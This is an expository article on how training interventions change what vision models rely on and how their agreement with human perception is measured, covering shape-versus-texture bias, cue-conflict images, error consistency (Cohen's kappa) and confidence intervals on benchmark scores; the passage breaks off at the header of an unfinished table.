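# Changing how vision models perceive images by training, and measuring their agreement with human perception

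## What it means for a vision model to perceive an image

A vision model is a computer program that takes an image and returns a judgment about it, often the name of the object in view. Engineers run the model on many example images and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples, rather than writing rules for getting from the pixels to the name. These models can name the objects in ordinary photographs about as accurately as people while relying on different parts and properties of the photographs than people do.

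Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, edited a photograph of a cat to give it an elephant's skin texture while keeping the cat's shape. People mostly name the shape in images of this kind. ResNet-50, a widely used model, assigned 63.9% of its probability to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri" (a lemur) and 9.6% to "black swan", leaving almost nothing for any sort of cat. It had assigned 71.1% to "tabby cat" on the original photograph. The researchers then trained a second ResNet-50 on images repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface texture no longer identified the object. They tested both models on images whose shape and texture came from different objects. Among the images that each model classified by either shape or texture, the original model classified 22% by shape and the new one 81%.

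The second model's answer of "cat" where the first answered "elephant" doesn't by itself show that the two see the image differently. The retraining might have changed the model's internal description of the image, only how its last step weighs that description, or merely how readily it answers "cat". Training on the repainted images is an example of a training intervention, a deliberate change to a model's training images, objective or supervision, made to alter what it learns to use. The intended result is perceptual alignment, which is agreement between a model and people in how they respond to images, always relative to a stated measure.

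People want vision models to agree with human perception partly because it makes the models' errors easier to predict. Robbins points out in *AI's vision problem* that a system relying on shape might mistake a hairless cat for a tiger but is unlikely to mistake it for an elephant. Another reason is robustness. A driver recognises a vandalised stop sign from its shape and context, but a system that depends on pixel patterns may group it with billboards. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, report that models trained towards human similarity judgments also performed better when the type of test image changed. Vision scientists want agreement because they use these networks as candidate models of human sight, and a network that reaches the right answer by a process unlike a human's is a poor candidate. Whether agreement also makes systems safer to use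 is a separate question.

### From pixels to an answer

An image classifier has two parts. The encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, the model's representation of that image (textbooks such as Torralba, Isola and Freeman's *Foundations of Computer Vision* also speak of an embedding). The readout, usually a single layer, turns the list into one score per category. If $\phi(I)$ stands for the representation of image $I$, the score of category $k$ is

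$$s_k = w_k \cdot \phi(I) + b_k .$$

The weights $w_k$ set how much each number in the representation counts for or against the category. The offset $b_k$ raises or lowers the score by the same amount for every image. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one: $p_k = e^{s_k} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For classification it is usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The training procedure works out which small change to each internal number would lower the loss, makes the change, and repeats this over many images. The loss has no term for shape, so any pattern that predicts the label will lower it, including the texture of an elephant's skin. Engineers can therefore use data augmentation to make a property a less useful clue. They add copies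 of the training images with that property altered, for example by cropping or recolouring, and keep the same labels.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller or more specific dataset. It can go wrong when the dataset is too small. Lampinen and Greff had millions of human judgments, but these covered only a few thousand images. Large models trained directly on the judgments overfitted, meaning they fitted those images too closely, and lost earlier skills. They therefore froze the main model and trained only an adapter, a small added component that transforms the main model's representation.

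Encoders come in two main designs. A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, slides a small grid of weights across the image, so each output depends only on neighbouring pixels (*Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning). Later layers do the same to the outputs of earlier ones, so they draw on wider regions of the image. The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Any patch can exchange information with any other from the first layer on.

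Vision models can also learn from signals other than category labels. CLIP, the model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from 400 million images paired with text. Its loss pulls each image's representation towards that of its own text and away from those of other images' texts. A vision-language model replies in sentences. In the usual arrangement, described in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), an image encoder feeds a small connector, which translates the representation into a form that a language model can process. The readout is then an entire language model, with its own prior over which answers are likely.

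### Four observable senses of "perceive"

Testing whether training has changed a model's perception requires a measurable definition of "perceive". Experiments can measure the choices a model makes, the image evidence that drives them, the similarity structure of its representation, and the differences it cannot detect. Even if a model matched people on all four, that would not settle whether it has experiences.

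The simplest of these are choices, such as "cat" or "elephant". A model's choices can agree with a person's for bad reasons. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) note in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that most photographs of a tench (a fish) in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled training photographs, show a fisherman holding it. A model may therefore choose "tench" because of the fisherman's hands.

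To find the evidence behind a choice, researchers alter part of the image and watch the output. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) the procedure is to locate the region that a question asks about, blur it, and compute

$$\mathrm{VSI} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\|\,f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma, q)\big),$$

where $f$ is the model's probability distribution over the next word, $q$ the question, $x$ the original image and $x_\sigma$ the blurred one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. A value near zero means that the blurred detail hardly affected the answer, even if the answer was correct. Large values are harder to read, because a blurred patch is itself an odd thing to find in a photograph.

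Similarity structure concerns the distances between representations and needs no category names. Lampinen and Greff give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely on background colour and texture. Distances can also hide what a network has learned. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two properties of a string of ones and zeros. The easy property was the value of one particular digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits added up to an odd number. The networks output both perfectly, yet the easy property accounted for far more of the variation in the representation. A plot of the representation's two main directions of variation showed two clusters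 that reflected the easy property alone. Someone who looked only at distances would have concluded that the networks had not learned the hard property.

The differences that a model cannot detect are the least intuitive of the four. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recorded a network's internal activity for a natural image at a chosen stage. They then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. Later stages treat the two images alike because they cannot recover a difference that an earlier stage has discarded. If people discarded the same differences, they should recognise the object in the synthetic image. In a test with 16 categories, people's recognition fell to near chance for images matched at the latest stages, many of which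 looked like static. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method adapted from eye tests, in which models answer questions about patterns of varying fineness. Some models had a band of highest sensitivity similar in shape to the human one. Some also changed their answers when the experimenters reworded the question, which suggests that an answer reflects more than what the model can detect.

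### What the model contains, what it uses and what it tends to answer

Training can change three parts of the scoring formula. It can change the representation $\phi(I)$, and so the information it contains. It can change the weights $w_k$, which determine which of that information the readout uses. It can also change the offsets $b_k$, which set the model's response preference, its tendency to give some answers regardless of the image. Any of these changes could switch the model's answer for the elephant-skinned cat from "elephant" to "cat".

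Hermann and Lampinen's *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) examines the difference between the information a network contains and the information it uses. They generated images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, trained networks to classify by one of the three, froze the networks, and then trained a simple decoder to recover each property from the upper layers. The decoder recovered a good deal even from untrained networks with random weights. In an untrained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer, shape less so, and texture least. Training made the target property easier to decode and the others harder, though they stayed above chance. Successful decoding therefore means little without a comparison to an untrained network.

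Their more surprising results came from training sets in which two properties predicted the label. When colour and shape both predicted it perfectly, the networks relied more on colour, and in some layers shape became less decodable than before training. In a non-visual version, a network relied more on an easy property that matched the label 80% of the time than on a difficult one that matched it 90% of the time. The difficult property was reliably decodable only when the network was using it. A model can therefore lack useful information because it learned to use an easier property instead.

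Kirichenko and colleagues think this outcome is less common in practice. They trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds on composite pictures in which every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. Accuracy was 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background but 94% with the birds on plain grey, so the encoders had captured the information about the bird. Pretraining these encoders on ImageNet must have helped, but the researchers found similar results on other datasets without it. Decoding failed mainly where the misleading clue was both perfectly reliable and much simpler than the real one.

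They also applied the distinction to shape and texture. They kept an ImageNet-trained encoder fixed and retrained only the last layer on the repainted images. The share of shape choices rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained on those images from the start. Retraining the last layer therefore produced about a fifth of the change, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs dropped from 76.0% to 65.1%. The encoder evidently held some usable shape information, but most of the shift seems to need a different encoder, or at least a more powerful readout than one layer. Retraining the last layer also doesn't remove the old clues. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, which includes work on medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that it can raise accuracy on the worst-off groups and still leave the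 model susceptible to misleading correlations.

Response preference calls for different arithmetic, which psychologists worked out for human observers. Suppose a model has to say whether two photographs show the same individual animal, the task in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026). If half the pairs match, a model that always says yes scores 50% without looking. Let $H$ be the rate of "yes" on matching pairs and $F$ the rate of "yes" on the rest. Then

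$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the model tells the two cases apart, and the criterion, $c$, measures its lean, with negative values favouring yes. A model with $H = 0.90$ and $F = 0.50$ is right 70% of the time. One with $H = 0.74$ and $F = 0.26$ is right 74% of the time. Both have a $d'$ of about 1.28. Training that turned the first into the second would raise accuracy by four points without making the model any better at telling animals apart.

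Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, make a similar distinction for naming. They generated pictures that shift gradually from duck to rabbit and recorded where each observer's answers switched and how abruptly. The eight classifiers they tested were more likely than people to answer "rabbit", and most of them switched more sharply. The difference in switching point could come from a general preference for "rabbit" or from a different weighting of ears and beaks.

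The last stages of a vision-language model can override good visual evidence. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with a direct readout of their own encoders on tasks such as judging depth. The full models did far worse, often close to chance. According to the project page, fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning any other component. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found a similar gap in judgments of the slant of a textured surface. A simple decoder recovered one measure of slant from the encoder almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.988$), while the models' stated judgments failed. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced the override layer by layer, using images in which the true count of something differs from the familiar one. In 62.5% of the cases where a 7-billion-parameter model ended up giving the familiar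 number, a decoder had put more than half its probability on the true count at some intermediate layer.

An override can even make a model look more human. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, showed people a short slanted line and a column of 11 dots, and asked which dot the line would hit if extended. The correct answer is the top dot. The 131 participants placed it, on average, between the fourth and fifth, and all five vision-language models erred in the same direction. In the one model whose internals the researchers examined, the answers were off by 4.2 dots counting from the top, but a decoder on its encoder was off by only 0.7. The model's choices therefore show the human illusion even though its encoder has the direction of the line about right. The same could be true of people, whose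 early visual signals may also carry the true direction. Watanabe and colleagues also report that the correct digit leads in the model's middle layers before later layers replace it. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a single figure whose correct answer is always 1, and a general bias towards "1" in those layers would look much the same. The encoder result came from a separate set of 68 images and does not depend on this finding.

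## Measuring whether models and people make the same mistakes

Two observers who each name 90% of a set of pictures correctly may get the same pictures wrong or entirely different ones. If they get different pictures wrong, they reach their answers differently, even though they are equally accurate. The psychologist David Green argued in 1964 that a theory of perception should predict responses to individual stimuli, not only averages, and that accuracy would stop being a good way to compare models once the models improved. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) applies this idea in a measure called error consistency, which compares a vision model and a person image by image.

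Two observers can make consistent errors while working in different ways, just as the sorting programs Quicksort and Mergesort return identical lists by different steps. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shared strategy.

### From shared errors to kappa

Suppose a model and a person classify the same 100 images. The model gets 80 right and the person 90, with the errors distributed like this:

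| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Model wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They have the same result, both right or both wrong, on 82 images, so the observed overlap $c_{obs}$ is 0.82. Much of that overlap comes from accuracy alone, because two observers who are usually right will usually be right together. To find out how much, imagine that the observers are independent, so that one's result on an image carries no information about the other's. If their accuracies are $p_i$ and $p_j$, they are both right with probability $p_i p_j$ and both wrong with probability $(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$. The expected overlap is therefore

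$$c_{exp} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74 .$$

Error consistency is the observed excess over this figure, divided by the excess that perfect overlap would give:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}} = \frac{0.82 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.31 .$$

The formula is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists had long used to measure how much two people agree when sorting the same items into categories. A value of 0 means chance-level overlap, 1 means the same result on every image, and a negative value means less overlap than chance. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models and people on questions about images, divides the number of disagreements by the number expected by chance. That ratio corresponds to $1-\kappa$. The example has 18 disagreements, 31% fewer than the 26 expected by chance.

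The model in the example could not have reached a kappa of 1, because it makes ten more errors than the person. Even if all ten of the person's errors were among the model's twenty, the model would still be wrong on ten images that the person got right. The overlap would then be 0.90, and kappa would be $(0.90-0.74)/0.26$, or about 0.62. In general, the overlap cannot exceed $1-|p_i-p_j|$. If only one observer makes errors, kappa is zero, and if neither does, kappa is undefined.

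This matters for training interventions because most of them change accuracy. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, describe an imaginary model that copies a person's result on some share of the images and answers the rest independently. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied. If they are not, kappa is that share multiplied by a factor that depends on both accuracies, except when the person gets exactly half of the images right, where kappa again equals the share copied. Applied to the example, their formula gives a copied share of 44%, with the model getting 72% of the remaining images right. Suppose training lifts the 72% to 90% and leaves the copied share unchanged. Kappa rises from 0.31 to 0.44, although the model copies no more from the person than before. A higher kappa after training should therefore be read alongside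 the change in accuracy.

### The model-vs-human benchmark

People and models both make too few errors on clear photographs for their mistakes to be compared well. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced model-vs-human, a benchmark built from 17 datasets of altered images. Five of the datasets each use a single alteration: sketches, outlines, silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Most of the other twelve apply distortions of varying strength, such as blur, noise, rotation and reduced contrast.

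Participants sat in a darkened room, saw each image for 200 milliseconds followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or airplane. The short exposure and the noise limit how long the brain can process the image, which makes the comparison with models that process it in a single pass fairer. Ninety people gave 85,120 responses, and four to ten people saw the same images in each dataset. Models trained on ImageNet choose among 1,000 finer categories, so the researchers averaged the probabilities of the fine categories within each broad one and took the broad category with the highest average as the model's answer.

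To score a model, the benchmark's software computes kappa between the model and each person at each distortion strength. It averages these values over people, then over strengths, then over the 17 datasets. The researchers left out the undistorted or easiest version of each distortion and every strength at which people averaged below 20% correct, since people who are guessing have no error pattern to match. Every dataset counts equally, so the 160 silhouettes carry as much weight as the 1,280 cue-conflict images.

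Averaging over distortion strengths can hide differences that depend on difficulty. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the same data after sorting the conditions by how hard people found them. Whether convolutional networks or vision transformers made the more human-like errors depended on whether the distortions were milder or more severe.

The first results, from 2020, showed that the convolutional networks of the day made much the same mistakes as one another, but that these had little in common with people's mistakes. On cue-conflict images, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, agreed with people no better, at 0.066, although it led a benchmark of similarity to the brain at the time. Its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711.

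The 2021 study tested 52 models and reached a more hopeful conclusion, though the field has changed since then. The best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the distorted datasets, but a large gap in error consistency remained. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, had the highest error consistency, at 0.281. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, had the highest accuracy, at 82.9%, but an error consistency of only 0.169. A standard ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.208 and an accuracy of 55.9%.

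On sketches, silhouettes, outlines, cue-conflict images and blurred images, where people were still more accurate than the models, the errors of more accurate models resembled people's errors more closely. On the other twelve test datasets, where the models were more accurate than people, the errors of more accurate models were no more human-like. Across all the models, those trained on larger datasets had higher error consistency, while the type of training objective had no significant effect of its own.

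In one of the study's smaller experiments, Geirhos and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with VGG-16, a network of a different design trained on the same photographs, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images. On outlines, kappa was 0.68 with VGG-16 and 0.10 with the second ResNet-50. On sketches the figures were 0.74 and 0.44, though on silhouettes they were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.67. Changing the training images can evidently affect which pictures a network gets wrong more than changing its design does. Some of the lower values may partly reflect a difference in accuracy between the two ResNets, which would cap their kappa.

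### How closely people agree with each other

A score of 0.281 is hard to interpret without the human ceiling, which is how much people agree with each other. The 2021 paper plots this ceiling but doesn't give the number. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) report it as 0.43 in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. They compared each person with the others who saw the same images, then averaged the results in the same way as for models.

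Wichmann and Brendel, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the original benchmark. Wolff and colleagues say that they halved the remaining gap between models and people, which fits the figure of 0.43 for people. The best earlier model scored 0.31, and theirs, which classified blurred versions of the test images, scored 0.37, so the gap shrank from 0.12 to 0.06.

The human ceiling is the average agreement between pairs of people, so a model can exceed it. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and models group visual elements, the average kappa over 45 pairs of people was 0.489, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. The strongest models reached 0.54 to 0.59. These scores don't make the models more human than people, because each person makes some errors that nobody else makes, which lowers the agreement between any two people. A model that matches what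 people have in common avoids part of that reduction. The most typical person had a kappa of 0.616 with the whole group, higher than any of the models.

Human ceilings also differ between experiments. *HumanVQA* reports agreement of 0.63 between one participant and the majority answer of the rest, and about 0.4 for the best models. A model's score on model-vs-human cannot be compared with that 0.63, which comes from different images, different viewing conditions and a comparison with a majority. *LAION-C* (2025), a newer set of distorted images for models trained on web-scale data, has only one human response per image. Agreement between people therefore cannot be measured, and the scores of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people have no human ceiling.

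Even when the ceiling comes from the same images, the comparison somewhat favors people. Klein and colleagues point out that participants have similar accuracies to one another, while a model's accuracy is often far from theirs. This difference in accuracy alone means that two people can reach a higher kappa than a model and a person can. It may explain part of the gap between 0.28 and 0.43.

### How uncertain the scores are

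Papers have often reported error consistency as a single number. Klein and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate how much such numbers could vary by chance. For a condition with 160 images, they drew 160 at random from the set with repeats allowed, so that some images appeared more than once and others not at all. They computed kappa on that draw, then repeated the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. For the model-vs-human benchmark, they applied all of the benchmark's averaging steps to each draw.

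The intervals were wide. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval at 400 trials was about 0.2 across, roughly the difference between people and models that the 2021 study had found. For the earlier example, with its kappa of 0.31, the standard large-sample formula gives an interval of about 0.1 to 0.5 with 100 images, and would give about 0.23 to 0.38 with 1,000.

Averaging over 17 datasets narrows the interval for a model's overall score, but every model's interval still overlapped with its neighbours' in the ranking. This was true even of CLIP, which led the second-placed model by 0.029, the widest gap near the top. Klein and colleagues also ranked the 52 models afresh on each of 10,000 draws and compared each ranking with the published one using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It averaged 0.88, so about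 94% of pairs kept their order and about 80 of the 1,326 pairs switched. The broad ranking is therefore fairly stable, but a model's exact place is not. The study's main conclusion, that people agree with each other more than any model agrees with them, also held.

Klein and colleagues found the same problem in Brain-Score, a benchmark of how similar models are to the brain, which CORnet-S once led. Brain-Score uses these human data for one of its behavioural scores. It does not store the models' individual answers, so they had to simulate them from the published scores. CLIP stayed first, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second.

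These intervals probably understate the uncertainty because the method, as described, resamples trials but not people. Most of the distortions had only four participants. If pairs of people differ as much as they did in *More Accurate, Less Human*, four other participants could have produced noticeably different scores.

Published comparisons often rely on differences smaller than this. *modelvshuman*, the benchmark's software page, lists scores to three decimals and orders models by their average rank on three measures, including error consistency. Models scoring 0.243 and 0.237 get different ranks, and the average rank does not show how small the difference was. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, reported that Imagen, an image generator they used as a classifier, had the most human-like errors so far. The evidence was Imagen's score of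 0.31, compared with 0.28 for CLIP and 0.26 for a very large vision transformer, all reported without intervals. They also trained a ResNet-50 on images with added noise, and its score rose from 0.21 to 0.24. Either difference could be real, but both are about the size of the lead that the benchmark could not resolve for CLIP.

Requiring two separate confidence intervals not to overlap is a rather strict test of whether training changed a model's score. The model classifies the same images before and after training, and the same people supply the reference, so both scores share much of their chance variation. Researchers can score both versions on each bootstrap sample and compute an interval for the difference. This requires no extra human data and may establish a gain that two separate intervals would leave in doubt. Without such an interval, a difference of 0.03 is weak evidence that training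 changed which images the model gets wrong.

Klein and colleagues recommend that new experiments use at least 1,000 trials per observer and images hard enough to keep accuracy near 75%, and always below 90%. Kappa would be easiest to interpret at 50% accuracy, but people lose motivation when a task is too hard, so experiments on people commonly aim for 75%. A thousand trials is still too few for very small effects. The width of an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so narrowing the simulated interval from 0.2 to 0.03 would take around 18,000 trials.

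### What kappa leaves out

Kappa depends only on whether each answer was right. If a person mistakes a blurred cat for a dog and a model mistakes it for an airplane, the two count as agreeing, just as if both had said "dog". With 16 categories, there are 15 possible wrong answers for each image, and error consistency doesn't distinguish between them. Xu and colleagues therefore also measure how often two observers choose the same category when both are wrong.

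Kappa also doesn't measure confidence. The table has the same entry for "cat" whether a person was sure or was guessing between two equally likely animals, and whether a model gave "cat" a probability of 0.99 or gave it 0.30 with every other category lower. Training could make a model less confident on the images that people find hard without changing its kappa, as long as its first choices stayed the same. A small shift in probabilities could also change kappa a lot if it changed the model's first choice on many images where the top categories were close.

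## Measuring whether shape or texture decides

Error consistency records which images a model and a person get wrong, but it doesn't show which property of an image led to either answer. The cue-conflict test, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in the 2018 paper with the elephant-skinned cat, is the usual way to find out. The score depends on whether an observer identifies such images by shape or by texture.

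The researchers also tried simpler images, such as black silhouettes and drawings of an object's edges. Networks named these much less accurately than people did. They may have been poor at using shape, or they may just have coped badly with images unlike the photographs they had trained on. Cue-conflict images reduce this problem because they look more like photographs.

### How the cue-conflict test works

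The mixed images are made from 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture picture is a close-up of skin or fur. For an object without a distinctive surface, such as a bottle, it shows many of those objects packed together. Geirhos and colleagues kept only pictures that all four networks in their study classified correctly, because a network that could not recognise a texture on its own would be unlikely to classify a mixed image by that texture.

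They combined the pictures by style transfer, which uses a trained network. The network's activity for the object photograph records which patterns appear where. The correlations between its feature detectors, taken over the whole texture picture, record which patterns tend to occur together but not where. Style transfer adjusts the pixels of a new image until the network's activity for it resembles that for the object photograph and the correlations resemble those for the texture picture.

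The researchers paired each of 16 shape categories with each of 16 texture categories and made five images for each of the 256 pairs, 1,280 in all. Eighty of the images pair a category with itself, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture, and do not count towards the score. Ten participants saw each image as briefly as in the model-vs-human experiments, then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers instructed them to click on the category they saw and told them that no answer was right or wrong. The networks chose among the same 16 categories.

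If an observer names the shape category on $n_s$ images and the texture category on $n_t$, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t} .$$

Shape bias is calculated only from answers that match either the image's shape category or its texture category. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks, all trained on ImageNet, scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

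Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people favor shape only out of habit and could stop when asked. They told ten new participants to ignore the textures, which barely changed the results. They told another ten to ignore the shapes and name the textures, but these participants still chose the shape on a substantial share of the images.

### Objections to the images and the score

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the images make networks more likely to answer by texture, and that the response screen made people more likely to answer by shape. Style transfer copies colours and bits of contour along with texture, so an image with the shape of a boat and the texture of a chair contains recognisable parts of chairs. A network that answers "chair" may be responding to those parts.

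Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape appears only once. This gives texture an advantage because convolutional networks pool evidence from all over an image. One of the 2018 control experiments by Geirhos and colleagues supports this objection. They cut textures out along an object's silhouette and left the background white, and the networks' preference for texture became weaker, even though the cut-outs lack the inner contours that style-transfer images keep.

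Participants clicked on icons that showed the outline of each category, so a participant who was unsure could have matched an outline in the image to one of the icons. The experiments with other instructions don't rule this out because they used the same icons, and nobody seems to have rerun the test with words instead of icons.

A person may also choose the shape because the texture is hard to make out. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants named 78% of the shapes correctly but only 42% of the textures. Agreement among them, measured by Fleiss' kappa (similar to Cohen's kappa, but for groups of raters), was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that many of the images seemed hard to recognise. The 95.9%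 therefore reflects both a preference for shape and difficulty in identifying textures, and the test cannot separate the two.

Kim and colleagues also object to restricting a network's answers to the test's own categories. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, and "rabbit" is not an option, the test records its answer as "cat". For convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, this restriction raised average accuracy from 4% to 20% on shapes and from 21% to 30% on textures. The restriction is reasonable for comparing networks with people, who had the same 16 options, but it can give a network credit for a shape that it would otherwise have called something else.

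The most serious problem in studying training interventions is that shape bias is a ratio. A network that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%. Shape bias can therefore rise after training because the network has become better at recognising shapes or because it has become worse at recognising textures.

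Shape bias is a ratio, so it can hide low accuracy on both shape and texture. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) gives an example. The study used three-dimensional computer models of objects, with substituted textures, seen from many viewpoints. When only an object's outer contour was visible, five high-performing networks classified 35% of the images by shape and 27% by texture. The resulting shape bias of 56% suggests a slight preference for shape. People who were told which cue to name got 87% of the shapes and 56% of the textures right. The tasks differed, since a classifier can't be instructed to attend to texture. But the paper points out that even the networks' shape and texture answers combined, at 62%, did not reach human accuracy for shape alone.

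### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weaken one property of an ordinary photograph, rather than putting two properties in conflict, and measure how much accuracy an observer loses. For each of the 16 categories they took 50 photographs, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and altered each in four ways. Cutting a photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its global shape, the arrangement of its large parts. Using a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the contour of an ear or a wheel. Applying a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, weakens texture. Converting the photograph to grey removes colour.

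Twenty participants each saw only one version of any photograph, just as briefly, and chose from an alphabetical list of category names. The score, relative accuracy, is accuracy on the altered photographs divided by accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
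| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when the filter weakened texture but only 28% when shuffling disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture.

The result counts against the simplest version of the texture hypothesis. If a network responded only to which surface patterns were present, shuffling should hardly affect it, because every piece keeps its pattern. But the comparison between 28% and 80% is uneven. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, about 18% of the shape remained after the finer shuffling and 52% of the texture remained after filtering, so a network that relied equally on both would lose more accuracy from the shuffling. The straight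 borders between the pieces, which don't appear in ordinary photographs, can also cause errors whichever property a network relies on.

Comparisons within a column are safer, because people and networks saw the same alterations. When the filter weakened texture, the ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy and people lost 2%. It therefore depended on texture more than people did, even though Burgert and colleagues reject the description "texture-biased". It also depended more on local shape, so in this experiment it differed from people by depending more on small-scale structure in general.

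Part of the dispute comes from different definitions. Geirhos and colleagues call any region with the same statistics throughout a texture, so a crowd of bottles counts as one. Burgert and colleagues use the word only for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail. They count the contours of parts as local shape, which would include the outline of one small bottle in the crowd. A single network could produce both groups' results if it relied on patterns larger than a shuffled piece (about 37 pixels wide) but much smaller than a whole object.

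The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the rise from 28% to 62% must come from their training. It is less clear whether the second one uses shape in a more human way. Burgert and colleagues warn that some training methods resemble the alterations they make to images. Kim and colleagues list the ingredients of eight ResNet-50 training recipes from the source that Burgert and colleagues cite for the modern ResNet-50. Every recipe involves either pasting rectangles from one photograph into another or blanking rectangles out. Training on such images exposes a network to misplaced blocks with straight edges, and that familiarity may explain some of the gain.

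### Scoring shape and texture in separate images

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, which presents shape and texture in separate images. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clock and hourglass, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry and brain coral, and collected 300 photographs per category. To make a shape image, their software finds the object, blurs its interior and traces the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches from the object's interior, away from the boundary, and rearranges them to remove the object's form without leaving a visible grid. The researchers then removed images in which the cue was unclear.

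People found the resulting images much easier to read than cue-conflict images. The 66 participants named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures.

A network's score depends on where it ranks the correct category among all the categories it knows. For $N$ shape images, with the correct category at rank $r_i$ on image $i$,

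$$\text{shape sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i} .$$

An image contributes 1 if the correct category comes first, 0.5 if it comes second and 0.01 if it comes hundredth. Texture sensitivity is the same average over the texture images. Kim and colleagues also compute a shape preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, but they publish the sensitivities alongside it.

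They then scored 32 ResNet-50 networks that differed in their training on both the old test and the new one. Four of them show how far the tests can diverge:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias (cue-conflict) | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
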